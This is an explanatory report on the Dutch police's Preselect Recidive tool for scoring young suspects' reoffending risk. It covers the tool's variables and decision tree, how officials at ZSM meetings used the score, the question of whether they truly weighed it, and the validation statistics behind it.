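# Reoffending risk scores for young suspects at the police station, and whether officials really weigh them

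## Risk scores, young suspects and what it means to weigh a score

A reoffending risk score is a number or a class (low, medium, high) that estimates how likely a person is to have a new offence recorded against them within a set period. Judges and parole boards, especially in the United States, see such scores when they decide about adults. Some justice systems produce them much earlier, when police question a suspect who is still a minor. The Dutch police did so from 2013 until December 2025 with a tool named Preselect Recidive. The government defended the tool by saying that people always made the decision and weighed the score against other information. Checking whether officials weigh a score or simply follow it requires first establishing what weighing it would involve.

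Suppose that police question a 15-year-old about a stolen phone. A computer uses existing police records to place him in the medium risk class. In the Netherlands, officials then discuss his case at the ZSM meeting, which the public prosecutor leads. They can offer him diversion through Halt, which runs short programmes for young people in place of prosecution. They can also have the Child Protection Board look further into his circumstances and advise on what should happen to him, or the prosecutor can prosecute. The last two options overlap in Dutch practice. The state secretary for justice, Struycken (2025), told parliament in written answers, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, that the Board investigates only once the prosecution service has decided to prosecute.

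### Why officials look ahead, and why so early

A criminal court decides what the evidence proves about a past act. In *AI-risicotaxatie*, an article on risk assessment in criminal law, de Vries, Bijlsma and colleagues (2021) count the gap between proving a past offence and predicting a future one among the basic problems of preventive sanctions. The gap is wider at the police station, because nobody has yet proved anything against the young suspect.

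Youth justice is forward-looking because its purpose is partly educational. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), a letter from the Dutch justice ministry to parliament, names the prevention of reoffending as the general starting point of youth criminal law. Officials therefore estimate at several stages how likely a young person is to offend again, which circumstances raise or lower that risk, and how they might influence his behaviour. The ministry's *Handleiding Landelijk Instrumentarium Jeugdstrafrechtketen (LIJ)* (2025), the manual for its youth assessment instruments, lists the questions that a youth offence raises: how serious it was, what his motives were, whether he might harm himself or somebody else, and whether he needs help for reasons that have little to do with crime. A score based on police records estimates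 only how likely he is to reoffend.

Officials make the estimate at the very start so that they collect no more information than they need. Under the manual, they use short instruments first, and longer ones only for young people whose risk looks higher or whose cases call for more drastic decisions. This spares many families a long inquiry. In its letter, the ministry also argues that a tool makes treatment fairer. Without one, an official may form a picture of a boy and then struggle to revise it when other facts come in, which the ministry calls tunnel vision, and two boys in the same position may be treated differently as a result. The argument has some merit, but a score that officials read first may also fix their impression of a boy.

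The early choice can affect, among other things, whether a young suspect gets a criminal record. The member of parliament Lahlah (2025) stated in *Motie van het lid Lahlah c.s* that the score can determine this, and parliament adopted the motion that September. Struycken had already told parliament that no direct consequence attached to a score. Both statements can be true, because a score with no fixed consequence can still change a decision that has large consequences.

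A risk score can also label a young suspect. In a later letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid concedes that instruments of this kind risk stigmatising side effects, including discriminatory outcomes. The label can follow the suspect beyond the police station, because the Child Protection Board considers the first police score alongside its own, much longer assessment when it looks for a suitable intervention.

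A low score can also leave a young person without help. Under the manual, the assessment ends if the offence is minor or moderately serious, the score is low and the prosecution service does not request an investigation, although the prosecutor may still seek a punishment. A boy with little in his police file but serious trouble at home could then go unnoticed. Halt has a safeguard for the young people it receives. According to the Algorithm Register's *Halt signalling tool*, a questionnaire helps staff judge whether a participant needs a referral. Further investigation is intrusive, but it can also lead to help. DSP-groep (2022) describes the Board's task as advising the prosecutor and judge on the punishment and on the behavioural intervention most likely to prevent reoffending.

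An added inquiry also adds a step to a process that is already slow. The justice inspectorate concluded in 2024 that young people in the Netherlands waited too long for a punishment or measure, and that the delay made it harder for youth justice to serve its educational purpose. A year is a long time for a fifteen-year-old. Struycken pointed out that officials can correct a wrong decision later; for instance, the Board may advise the prosecutor to send a boy to Halt after all. But by then he has already been through the investigation.

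### Tools, and ways of responding to them

In the oldest method of judging risk, an expert examines a person and decides from experience which facts count and how much. De Vries and colleagues call this unstructured clinical judgement, and warn that the expert's prejudices about what predicts crime can influence it. The alternatives use a fixed procedure for some or all of the assessment.

An *actuarial tool* combines recorded facts by a set formula and leaves no room for the user's judgement. For example, a tool might give two points for each earlier police registration and three for a first contact before the age of 14, and rate any total from five to nine as "medium". A boy with two registrations and a first contact at 13 would score seven and be rated medium, regardless of which officer used the tool or what his teacher thought of him. Many such tools rely largely on static factors, such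 as past offences, which treatment cannot change. De Vries and colleagues report critics' objection that these factors give an intervention nothing to work on.

In *structured professional judgement*, a professional rates a set list of risk factors and then forms an overall view, which may differ from a rating based on the list alone. A psychologist might tick truancy, delinquent friends and conflict at home, then learn that the boy moved in with his aunt last month and no longer sees those friends, and so rate his risk lower. Knowledge of the individual is meant to improve the prediction, though some researchers doubt that it does.

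The Dutch government applied this second term to the ZSM meeting as a whole, reasoning that professionals there added their own judgement to an instrument's output. The description fits only if the professionals do form their own judgement, which is the point in dispute.

Two neutral terms describe what officials do with a score. *Adherence* means that the final decision matches the recommendation attached to the score, for whatever reason. If a medium score comes with advice to investigate further, and the officials investigate because the school has reported fights, that is adherence, even if nobody looked at the score. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation, such as when the officials see the medium score and decide that the boy needs no further assessment.

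Three other terms each describe a kind of error. *Automation bias* is following a machine's output when other available information should have led to a different decision. For example, two of the registrations behind a boy's high score might belong to his brother. If the file contains a note about this and officials still order an investigation because of the score, they are showing automation bias. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithmic decision support in organisations, attributes the error to people who neither question wrong advice nor look for more information.

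Some officials follow a score for reasons other than trust in computers. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions officials who lack the time, context or skill to do more than "rubber stamp" a prepared decision, and others who follow the computer to reduce their responsibility. The result looks the same, but the remedies would differ, because a warning about overtrust does little for an official who has too little time for each case.

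*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. A prosecutor who once saw a low-scoring boy commit a robbery may disregard every low score from then on, even though she knows the scores have a better record than her hunches. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts aversion, which harms decisions through too little compliance, with automation bias, which harms them through too much. One official can show both through *selective adherence*, following the score when it fits what he already believes and ignoring it when it does not. If he distrusts boys from a certain neighbourhood, for example, he may cite their high scores as proof and dismiss their low ones as incomplete data. Averaged over all his cases, his use of the scores could look balanced. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term in the title of a 2022 article on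 public officials and algorithmic advice, which is cited in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions.

### Four meanings of "weighing"

The claim that officials weigh a score can amount to any of the following:

1. Authority: the official could have decided otherwise.
2. Departure: the official sometimes does decide otherwise.
3. Good reasons: when the official departs from the score, the facts of the case justify it.
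4. Effect: without the score, the official would have decided differently in at least some cases.

An official can easily have full authority to depart from a risk score and still not weigh it. For example, a prosecutor reads the file on a stolen phone, sees that the boy threatened the victim, and settles on further investigation. Only then does she open the score. It is medium, and she writes in the file that she has taken it into account. She was free to choose something else, but the score had no effect on her decision, since she would have ordered the same investigation if it had been low or if the computer had been out of order.

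An official weighs a score, in the ordinary sense of the word, only if the decision responds to both the score and the rest of the file. An effect on the decision is also not enough by itself, since the score has its greatest effect when an official copies it every time. The table compares three imaginary officials with the same authority who decide whether to investigate a boy further.

| Score | Rest of the file | Copies the score | Ignores the score | Weighs both |
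|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reassuring | No | No | No |
| Low | Worrying | No | Yes | Yes |
| High | Reassuring | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | Worrying | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the score and the file point the same way, nobody can tell the three officials apart. Such cases may well be common, because both draw partly on the same police records. The official who ignores the score departs from it in two of the four situations, while the official who weighs both departs from it in only one. So the rate at which officials override the score does not show whether they weigh it carefully or follow it blindly.

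### Which evidence can settle which meaning

Statutes, manuals and ministers' statements can establish little more than who has authority to decide. The assurance that people always make the decision is a claim about authority, and so is the wording of the legal standard of meaningful human intervention. Whether practice meets that standard is a separate question. Struycken also acknowledged that the score helped to steer the decision, which is a claim about the score's effect that no manual can verify.

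Counting how often officials depart from the score requires records of the score's recommendation and what the officials did in each case. If the officials also wrote down their reasons, the records give some evidence of whether those reasons were good.

Judging those reasons requires knowing how well the score predicts reoffending, because departing from a score that predicts poorly takes less justification than departing from one that predicts well. Validation studies test this by comparing scores with later offences, though they do not observe officials. Outcomes are also an unreliable check on individual decisions. If a high-scoring boy gets help and stays out of trouble, the score may have been wrong or the help may have worked. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid raised this difficulty when parliament asked it to count false alarms.

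Measuring a score's effect means comparing the decision an official makes with the score to the one they would have made without it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment and judges, sets this out in symbols. The machine bases its prediction on recorded facts X, such as age and criminal history. The human sees X and also facts U that no database holds, such as remorse, but is subject to noise ε, such as fatigue or a suspect's demeanour. D(H) is the decision a human makes alone, and D(H+M) is the decision the same human makes with the machine's advice. The effect of the advice is the difference between the two, but nobody can observe both for the same suspect on the same day.

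Researchers therefore compare groups. A field comparison looks at real decisions made with a score and similar decisions made without one, but the cases may not be similar enough unless chance determined who received the score. A controlled experiment gives participants invented or past cases and varies what they see. The experimenter can test for automation bias by pairing a wrong score with facts that contradict it, but participants know that no child's future depends on their answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that accuracy does not settle whether a recommendation affects decisions, since even a very accurate one changes little if judges routinely disregard it.

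Interviews and observation can show the reasons an official gives, the minutes available for each case and who speaks first in the meeting, all of which the other methods miss. They are weakest at showing the score's effect on decisions, because an official can sincerely describe how she used a score but cannot observe what she would have decided without it.

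## The Dutch tool Preselect Recidive: how the score was made and used

The University of Amsterdam developed Preselect Recidive, and the Dutch police began using it in 2013. According to the parliamentary exchange *Vragen van de leden Kathmann en Mutluer* (Kathmann, Mutluer and Struycken, 2025), the researchers drew two random samples from the national police database, built the model on one and tested it on the other. The manual for the youth assessment instruments contains the complete scoring rules, so anyone can work out by hand how a given boy would have scored. Child Protection Board staff sometimes had to do this when the computer had produced no score.

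### From questioning to a colour on a screen

The tool covered young people whom the police questioned as suspects of a crime committed between the ages of 12 and 18, if the police meant to send the file to the prosecution service or to Halt. Nobody filled in a form to produce the score. According to the manual of the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the computer calculated it as soon as an officer entered an arrested suspect in the custody system or, if the police had summoned the suspect instead, when an officer put the case forward for the ZSM meeting. The calculation went back five years, so a suspect's risk class could fall as old entries dropped out. The computer calculated a new score if the police later questioned the suspect about another crime.

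The result appeared on a screen called the suspects monitor, in green for low, yellow for medium or red for high. A number from 1 to 20 next to the colour showed the risk group, which determined the class. Police and Board staff could click on the score to open a report with the underlying details. The manual describes no such option for the prosecutor, who made the decision.

The colour could also be out of date. For a summoned suspect, the first score left out the new offence. The computer recalculated scores every two hours and then needed up to another hour to finish updating them. An official who looked early could therefore see green for a boy whose score would later turn yellow. To tell whether the score was current, the official had to check the date in the detailed report.

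### Ten variables and twenty groups

The computer took ten facts from the police records:

1. the number of incidents in which the youth was a suspect;
2. the number of incidents in the category "other, with violence" in which he appeared in any role;
3. the number of different types of incident in which he was a suspect;
4. the number of incidents in which somebody living with him was a suspect;
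5. his or her sex;
6. his age when the police first registered him, in any role;
7. his present age;
8. the number of incidents in which the police listed him as "involved";
9. the number of property offences without violence in which he was a suspect;
10. the number of property offences with violence in which he was a suspect.

The third variable uses eight types of incident. The police divide incidents into property, public order, sexual and other, and split each group into those with and without violence. Members of parliament called the eighth variable the bystander variable.

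None of the ten is a conviction. The unproven suspicion that brought the boy to the police station already counts as one incident. Struycken told Kathmann and colleagues that a registration stopped counting if a court acquitted the youth or the prosecutor dropped the case because the police had wrongly suspected him. He gave no such assurance about cases that prosecutors drop for other reasons, such as thin evidence. An acquittal can help only with later scores, because the computer produces the first one long before any trial. Struycken also accepted that the chance of being caught affects how representative the data are. Two boys who behave alike can have different files if the police patrol one boy's street more often.

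Under the ministry's manual, "any role" includes witnesses, victims, people who suffered a loss and people who reported a crime. A boy who reported the theft of his bicycle at 13 has a first registration at 13, just like a boy the police caught shoplifting at that age.

The tool used a decision tree rather than adding up points. Each answer determined the next question, and the branches ended in the 20 groups. Groups 1 to 8 were low risk, 9 to 14 medium and 15 to 20 high. The first question was how many types of incident the youth had been a suspect in. Three or more types meant high risk, whatever else the file contained. A youth with only one type could never score high, and a girl with only one type always scored low. The remaining variables mainly affected the scores of boys with one or two types.

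Some of the branches look odd. A girl with two types was medium risk at 15 and low risk at 16. A boy with two types and no housemate on file was low risk, unless he also appeared in an incident of "other" violence, which made him medium risk. That variable covered every role in an incident, so he might have been the victim.

### One boy and seven versions of his file

In a hypothetical case, the police question a 15-year-old about a phone he stole from a changing room without violence. They have never suspected him before. His older brother, who lives at home, has been registered as a suspect twice. At 13, the boy reported his bicycle stolen.

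The tree first checks the number of types, which is one for him. He is a boy, and the police have never listed him as "involved". Because of his brother, he has more than one housemate registration. The last check on this branch is for any property offence without violence, and the phone counts as one. This puts him in group 10, medium risk, and his name appears in yellow.

The table shows what happens when one thing in his file changes. The last two rows both start from an additional offence.

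| The boy's file | Group | Class |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | Medium |
| No housemate has been a suspect | 4 | Low |
| The brother has one registration instead of two | None | Unclear |
| The boy used violence to take the phone | 5 | Low |
| The suspect is a girl with the same file | 2 | Low |
| He was also a suspect in a public-order incident at 15 | 16 | High |
| The same, but he never reported the bicycle | 9 | Medium |

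The brother alone moves the boy from green to yellow. The third row shows a gap in the printed rules. For a boy like this one, or a girl with a single type of incident, the rules cover zero housemate registrations and more than one, but not exactly one. Elsewhere the same table treats zero and one together, so the software may have done that here too. Board staff working out the score by hand would have had to guess.

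In the fourth row, a robbery gives a lower class than a theft because the tool estimated the chance of any new offence. According to the manual, thieves reoffend more often on average than people who commit serious violence or sexual offences. A low class therefore did not mean that the offence was minor, and officials had to judge its seriousness separately.

Counting the stolen bicycle is harder to defend. Once the boy has a second type of incident, the tree splits on whether the police first registered him at 14 or younger. He reported the theft at 13, so he becomes high risk. Across the whole group, early contact with the police in any role may go together with later offending, and the tool estimates averages. But an official who knows that this boy's early contact was as the victim of a bicycle theft has a good reason to give the red rating less weight. The colour doesn't show this,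 so the official has to open the detailed report and trace the branch to find out.

Kathmann and Mutluer asked whether it was right to count bystander and housemate registrations, and whether this amounted to guilt by association. Struycken answered Kathmann and colleagues that exposure to crime, or pressure to take part in it, is a known risk factor for reoffending. He added that the police scored only youths who were themselves suspects, and that the tool advised on further assessment and had no bearing on guilt or the level of punishment. His answer addresses legal guilt but not the burden, because if two boys have the same phone and the same past, the tool advises further assessment only for the one with the brother.

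In its letter to parliament of 6 March 2025, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid named housemate registrations and sex as variables that might discriminate, and said it had asked the researchers to look at them closely. Until a new version was ready, officials were to keep the problem in mind, with the help of an extra work instruction. But an official cannot work out whether a boy's square would still be yellow without his brother's registrations just by keeping the problem in mind. He would need the table and the boy's file, and would have to run the tree again.

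### Further assessment, or a criminal record?

Each score came with advice on whether further assessment was desirable. Struycken said the score was used only for that question, while Lahlah thought it could affect whether a suspect got a criminal record. The government's own documents link further assessment to criminal records.

The score first affects a case through the routing rules in the ministry's manual. A youth who meets the Halt criteria, and whose offence is suitable for Halt, is offered a Halt programme. For other youths, the manual requires Ritax A, the shorter form of the Board's own risk assessment, if there is a medium or high score, a serious offence, a request from the prosecutor or a period in police custody. The manual describes its instruments as aids to the official's own analysis, yet it words this step as a rule.

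Struycken notes in a footnote that the Board investigates only after a decision to prosecute. The boy with the phone scored yellow, so the advice is to assess him with Ritax A, which only the Board carries out at this stage. Officials who follow that advice therefore also need a decision to prosecute. If his brother had stayed out of trouble, the boy would have scored green, and the advice would not have involved the Board.

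This does not prove that scores caused prosecutions. A prosecutor may decide to prosecute based on the evidence and the offence, and only then use the score to settle how much the Board should find out. In that case the score leads to an investigation of the boy but does not affect whether he gets a record. The officials could instead start from the colour, which was on the screen before they discussed the case. They might see yellow, agree that somebody should look into his home life, and prosecute because that is how the Board becomes involved. The score, which formally concerned assessment, would then have helped bring the boy to court over a phone.

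The rules are least clear about a boy who qualifies for Halt and also has a medium score. One passage of the manual deals with Halt first and sends youths to Ritax "in other cases", which implies that a medium score should not block diversion. A later passage lists a medium score among the grounds for Ritax A, with no exception for Halt cases. The manual also says that the tool could, where relevant, estimate a youth's willingness to cooperate with Halt. None of the ten variables measures willingness, and the table of 20 groups contains no estimate of it, but the remark shows that the tool's makers expected officials to have it at hand when they considered diversion.

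In a January 2026 letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid described a wider role for the score. It wrote that participants in the meeting used the advice, along with facts such as the nature and seriousness of the offence, to choose a suitable next step for the youth. Diversion and prosecution are both possible next steps. By this description, Lahlah is right about what the score could do, but we can't tell from it how often the score did so.

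The Board had to destroy its report if the prosecutor later dropped the case, for example for lack of evidence, but the youth could do little to correct the score. Struycken saw no reason to let young people or their parents object to it, because no decision rested on the score alone. Many never learned that the score existed. According to the ministry's letter of March 2025, before the tool ended only youths whom the Board investigated were told their score, some time after the meeting, while those who went to Halt were not told. The ministry's reason was that officials made no further use of the Halt group's scores, which is true of the period after the meeting but overlooks their use at the meeting itself.

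### The score in the Board's advice

Ritax differs from the police score in almost every respect. A Board investigator talks to the youth and his parents, telephones his mentor at school, and fills in a long list of items. Some are facts, such as days spent at school or at work. Others call for judgement, for instance whether his friends are mostly a good or a bad influence. The items cover nine areas:

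- family
- school
- work, leisure and money
- relationships
- alcohol, drugs and gambling
- mental health
- attitude
- aggression
- skills

The computer adds up the item scores in each area and produces a total, called the dynamic risk profile. It is "dynamic" because it is based on circumstances that can change, whereas the police score used only fixed ones.

If the total on Ritax A is medium or higher, the investigator goes on to Ritax B, which covers all the items of Ritax A in more depth. A youth in police custody gets a shortened version, because the Board has little time before his appearance in front of the investigating judge. The computer calculates no profile from this version. If the judge then orders pre-trial detention, Ritax B always follows, even when the judge suspends the detention and lets the youth go home.

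Ritax can also have consequences outside criminal law. Since October 2024 the investigator's answers have fed a further model, the Module Zorg, which signals whether a child's home situation may call for youth care or child protection. The Board can then start a separate civil procedure. The boy with the phone got a yellow square because of his brother, and it may lead to an official inquiry into how his parents are raising him. Depending on what the investigator finds, that could be a heavy intrusion or overdue help. A boy with a green score and no other ground for Ritax does not get the module.

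The police score stayed in the case even after an investigator had visited the family at home and learned far more than the police computer held. According to the ministry's manual, Board staff entered the score into their own case system, from which it passed into the application for the youth assessments. The ministry's letter of March 2025 confirms that the Board still weighed it alongside Ritax.

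On the same day as that letter, Struycken told Kathmann and colleagues that the score could be used only in the ZSM meeting and for no other purpose. But in the same answers he wrote that the score and the Ritax profile together pointed towards the interventions that the Board recommends to prosecutors and judges. The manual supports this wider account of how the score was used. So the police score could affect a young suspect twice, first when officials decided whether the Board should investigate him and again when the Board advised on what to do with him.

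The second use can lead the investigator to count the same fact twice. Suppose she finds that the brother is a bad influence and records this under family or relationships. She then reads that the police computer rated the boy medium risk and takes this as independent support for her view, although the brother is also the reason for the medium score. To weigh her finding and the score properly, she needs to know what went into each, and she can't learn that from the risk class alone.

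### Follow the Money and the use outside the meeting

Most of this was unknown to the public until 20 January 2025, when the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money published an article on the tool. Its headline called the algorithm unreliable and accused it of branding young people as future criminals. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verzoek vaste commissie JenV reactie op artikel van Follow the Money* (2025), a briefing note for the state secretary, summarises the article's main claims that the police and the justice authorities scored tens of thousands of young people a year, that the predictions often turned out wrong, and that the consequences could be large. The note does not dispute the yearly number, but gives no official count. A tool used on that scale can affect many cases even if it changes only a small share of decisions.

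Kathmann and Mutluer submitted their questions four days after the article appeared. They quoted four researchers at Radboud University, who considered the tool's predictive value limited and its possible consequences for young people risky. Struycken rejected the claim about risky consequences. In his view, the advice helped officials find a suitable intervention, and the score was never decisive precisely because its predictions were imperfect.

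One of the questions was about organisations that used the tool to list young people likely to offend. In its letter of March 2025, the ministry did not confirm that such lists existed, but it acknowledged that some users had applied the scores locally in ways the tool was not intended for. It reported that the police had taken measures to stop this. It did not say where this had happened, how many young people were affected or what had happened to them as a result.

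The system made it easy to use scores outside the meeting. Under the manual, police and Board staff could save the detailed report as a file and send it to any email address, and could retrieve a score long after the case had left the meeting. Whoever received the report saw a colour and a group number without the discussion that was supposed to accompany them. The government's defence of the tool depended on the prosecutor, police, Board and Halt sitting together with other information about the youth, a safeguard that was missing when the score was used outside the meeting.

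### From a model to a count

The tool's revision began with a routine study, not with the article. The government aimed to test each of its instruments about every five years. Its study of Preselect Recidive began in 2019, but problems with the supply of data delayed it until 2023. The study found that the model predicted less well than before. The ministry and the organisations that used the tool considered suspending it but decided to carry on. A follow-up study in 2024 examined what needed to change, and in March 2025 the government still planned to switch to a new version by the end of that year.

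The police stopped using the old tool in December 2025, before the new version was ready. In a letter of January 2026, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wrote that it needed more time to make the instrument accurate and ethically sound, and to fit it to the developing law on artificial intelligence and algorithms. The letter also says that a data protection assessment will follow once development resumes, which means that work on the new version had halted. The ministry promised to discuss stigma and other risks with outside experts, and to introduce the tool only if it passed these checks. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Voortgangsbrief Justitiële Jeugd april 2026* (2026), a briefing note on the next progress letter about youth justice, lists that letter's eight subjects, and Preselect Recidive is not among them.

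In the meantime, officials at the ZSM meeting see a simple count of the offences for which the police have treated the youth as a suspect in the past five years. They also see advice on whether this count is a reason for further assessment. The ministry justified the change by citing research in which earlier offences were among the best indicators of later ones.

The change makes a large difference for the boy with the phone. His brother, his sex, his age and the bicycle no longer count. If the phone itself is included, his number is one, the lowest any suspect can have, so advice that applied to him would have to apply to every suspect.

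For other boys the count is cruder. Suppose the police have suspected one boy of five thefts and another of three offences, each of a different type. Under the old rules the first boy was low risk, provided that nobody at home had been a suspect and the police had rarely listed him as involved, while the second was high risk. Now the first boy ranks higher, with a count of five against three, so any cut-off that picks out the second also picks out the first. The ministry's letter contains no figures on how well the count predicts reoffending, and it does not give the number at which the advice changes.

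The officials' position has changed less than the calculation. They still sit in the same meeting, with the same authority, and receive a count from police records with a recommendation attached. If a fixed cut-off produces that recommendation, the count is an actuarial tool with one variable instead of ten. An official who used to follow the yellow square can follow the new advice in the same way.

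Officials now have a better chance of checking the figure. An official who sees a three can ask what the three incidents were, and may find that one was a playground quarrel and another rests on a doubtful identification. She can then judge how much the number means. A group number from a decision tree did not prompt such a question, and officials needed a report and a table to answer it. Whether officials now ask depends on how much time they have for each case and whether they look at the number or go straight to the advice beside it.

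## Validation studies: how often the score was right

Whether officials at the ZSM meeting relied too much on Preselect Recidive depends partly on how well it predicted reoffending. An official who follows a score makes a mistake only if he knew better, or could have known better by reading the file or telephoning the school. Suppose the computer rates a boy high risk and the prosecutor has nothing else on him except last night's police report. She would be foolish to ignore the rating if boys who receive it usually reoffend, but she has no reason to act on it if they reoffend hardly more often than other boys. To measure how well a score predicts, researchers conducting validation studies take a group of youths with known scores, wait some years, and look up which of them have a new offence on record.

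### What the AUC measures

Most validation studies sum up their result in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). Pick at random one youth who reoffended and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the reoffender had the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

The AUC measures how often a reoffender has a higher score than a youth who did not reoffend. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three reoffenders have scores of 16, 11 and 5, and three other youths have scores of 12, 4 and 2, there are nine possible pairs of a reoffender and another youth. The 16 is higher than all three of the other youths' scores, and the 11 and the 5 are each higher than two. The tool therefore ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.78.

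The AUC measures only how well the score ranks suspects by risk. If youth crime fell and every risk group reoffended half as often, the order of the groups would stay the same and the AUC might hardly change, but a red square would now mean half the risk it used to. An official who sees a red square therefore needs to know about the score's *calibration*, which is how closely predicted reoffending rates match observed ones. An AUC of 0.73 does not show how many of a hundred boys with a red square the police will register again.

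Dutch judges who receive risk assessments have the same difficulty. De Keijser and van Wingerden (2025) conclude in *Het onzekere risico en de beslissing van de rechter* that error margins are not communicated well enough. At the ZSM meeting, the screen showed a colour and a group number without a margin of error.

### Van der Put's studies, 2012 to 2023

When Kathmann and other members of parliament asked for the research behind the tool, Struycken referred them to four publications by van der Put of the University of Amsterdam, where the tool was developed: a 2012 report, a 2014 journal article, a 2015 report on development and validation, and a 2023 validation report. So the tool's makers, or people close to them, did the testing. An independent committee of academics reviewed the results for the ministry, which is a useful check but a weaker one than a new study by outsiders.

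*Youth Actuarial Risk Assessment Tool (Y-ARAT)* (van der Put, 2014) describes a tool that was designed to let police officers without clinical training estimate risk for large groups of young offenders. Van der Put built the model on the records of 2,501 young offenders and tested it on another 2,499. The second group was needed because a decision tree can pick up chance patterns in the data it is built on. If four 15-year-old girls in the first sample happened to reoffend, the tree may add a branch for 15-year-old girls that has no predictive value outside that sample. The AUC was 0.73 and differed little between the two samples, so chance patterns cannot have contributed much. The test is weaker evidence of how well the model would work in later years, since a model that fits the youths of one period can fit the next generation badly.

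The article describes a tool closely related to the one in the manual, but perhaps not the same version. Both tools use ten variables, but the article's tool sorts young offenders into five risk groups, while the manual's has twenty groups and three classes. The file name of the 2015 report refers to a "new model". The figure of 0.73 is therefore a good guide to how well police records could predict reoffending at the time, but a less certain guide to the accuracy of the colours that officials later saw.

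People also disagreed about what to call the result. Van der Put described an AUC of 0.73 as moderate, and as sufficient for a screening instrument. Struycken told parliament that the tool's accuracy at its development had been high by international standards. Both descriptions are defensible. Among his sources Struycken listed a paper by Rice and Harris on converting the AUC into other measures of effect. One such measure is *d*, the distance between the average scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width,

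AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. By convention, social scientists call a *d* of 0.8 large. It corresponds to an AUC of 0.71, so 0.73 counts as a large effect. It also means that the tool gets about 27 out of every 100 pairs the wrong way round. "Large" compares the tool with other findings in social science, where strong effects are rare, and this is little comfort to a boy in one of the 27 pairs.

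By 2023 the tool was predicting reoffending "somewhat" less well than before, according to a March 2025 letter from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid. The ministry explained in general terms that society and the group of young suspects change, and that factors that once mattered may no longer do so. Struycken called the remaining accuracy acceptable by international standards. In these documents, neither he nor the ministry gave the new AUC or the share of youths in each class who had reoffended.

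Struycken told Kathmann and colleagues that the researchers had to change the statistical model to improve its predictions, redraw the boundaries between low, medium and high risk, and check whether each variable should stay in the model. The boundaries matter most for the officials. A weaker AUC means that the tool more often puts two youths in the wrong order, but if the boundaries are outdated, the colours may mislead even where the order is right. If boys in group 10 had come to reoffend as rarely as boys in group 6 once did, their yellow squares should have turned green. Officials went on using the old boundaries until the tool ended in December 2025.

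The government drew two different conclusions from the same decline in accuracy. In March 2025 it argued that acceptable accuracy justified keeping the tool until a new version was ready. In January 2026 the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid gave the fall from good to acceptable as a reason for having stopped using the tool, citing no newer measurement. But by then the new version was late, and the ministry had to account for a tool it had already withdrawn.

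### What the 13% figure leaves open

Lahlah asked the government in a motion to find out how many young people had wrongly received a raised score (a false positive). The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid answered in January 2026 that 13% of the youths scored by the tool had a medium or high score and no registered reoffence within three years. The 13% is a share of all scored youths, including those with low scores, who cannot be false positives, so the error rate among youths with medium or high scores is higher.

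Two other shares can be just as important. One is the share of youths with a medium or high score who did not reoffend, which an official looking at a yellow square needs to know. The other is the share of non-reoffenders who had a medium or high score, which is the risk that a boy who will stay out of trouble gets such a score. Neither can be calculated from the 13%, as the table shows with two invented groups of 1,000 youths that both match the ministry's figure.

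| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Youths who reoffended within three years | 400 | 200 |
| Youths who did not | 600 | 800 |
| Youths with a medium or high score | 400 | 250 |
| Of these, youths who did not reoffend | 130 | 130 |
| False positives as a share of all scored youths | 13% | 13% |
| As a share of those with a medium or high score | 32.5% | 52% |
| As a share of those who did not reoffend | 21.7% | 16.3% |
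| Reoffenders with a low score | 130 | 80 |

In group A, about two in three boys with a medium or high score are registered again. In group B, slightly less than half are, so a medium or high score is wrong more often than it is right. The tool ranks boys by risk about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.73 in group A and 0.72 in group B when medium and high count as one class. The scores are wrong more often in group B because reoffending is less common there. Where few youths reoffend, many of those flagged by even a decent tool would not have reoffended.

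The ministry did not publish the share of youths who had a medium or high score. Dividing the 13% by that share would give the error rate among those youths. The headline figure could also improve without the predictions getting any better. If the police scored another 1,000 youths, all first-time shoplifters with low scores, the 13% would fall to 6.5%, but the same 130 youths would still have a raised score that turned out wrong.

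The youths in the last row scored low but reoffended. An official who trusted the green square may have overlooked a boy who needed help. Group A has as many of these false negatives as false positives, but the motion did not cover them.

### When a failed prediction is not a mistake

The ministry gave the 13% figure reluctantly, because it considers false positives a poor measure for a risk tool. It is partly right. A high score is an estimate of probability, so a boy who receives one and never reoffends may well have had a high risk, just as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain isn't necessarily wrong if the day stays dry. Nobody can prove that the tool misjudged any particular one of the 130 youths in the table.

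If it rains on only 30 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, her forecasts are bad. A risk tool can be tested the same way if somebody publishes the share of youths in each risk class who reoffended. The ministry's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer rates per class to a count of false positives, but it doesn't justify giving parliament neither.

Struycken had earlier raised another objection with Kathmann and colleagues, that the tool produces three risk classes rather than a "yes" or "no", and even a boy with a low score has some chance of reoffending. This is correct in theory, but in practice officials had to use the three classes to decide on further assessment, and medium and high both counted in favour of it. A summary by WODC (2021), the justice ministry's research centre, treats a medium to high risk as a single condition, alongside a serious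 offence and police custody. It is therefore fair to count medium and high together as a "yes" for the decision that the tool was meant to support.

The ministry also pointed out that help may prevent reoffending. Suppose 60 of 100 boys with red squares would reoffend without help, and a good programme keeps 15 of them out of trouble. The police then register 45 reoffenders, and the 15 successes look like false alarms. This is a real problem that more careful counting will not solve, but it also affects the ministry's preferred measure, the AUC, which uses the same later offences. Each of those 15 boys counts as a non-reoffender with a high score, which lowers the AUC.

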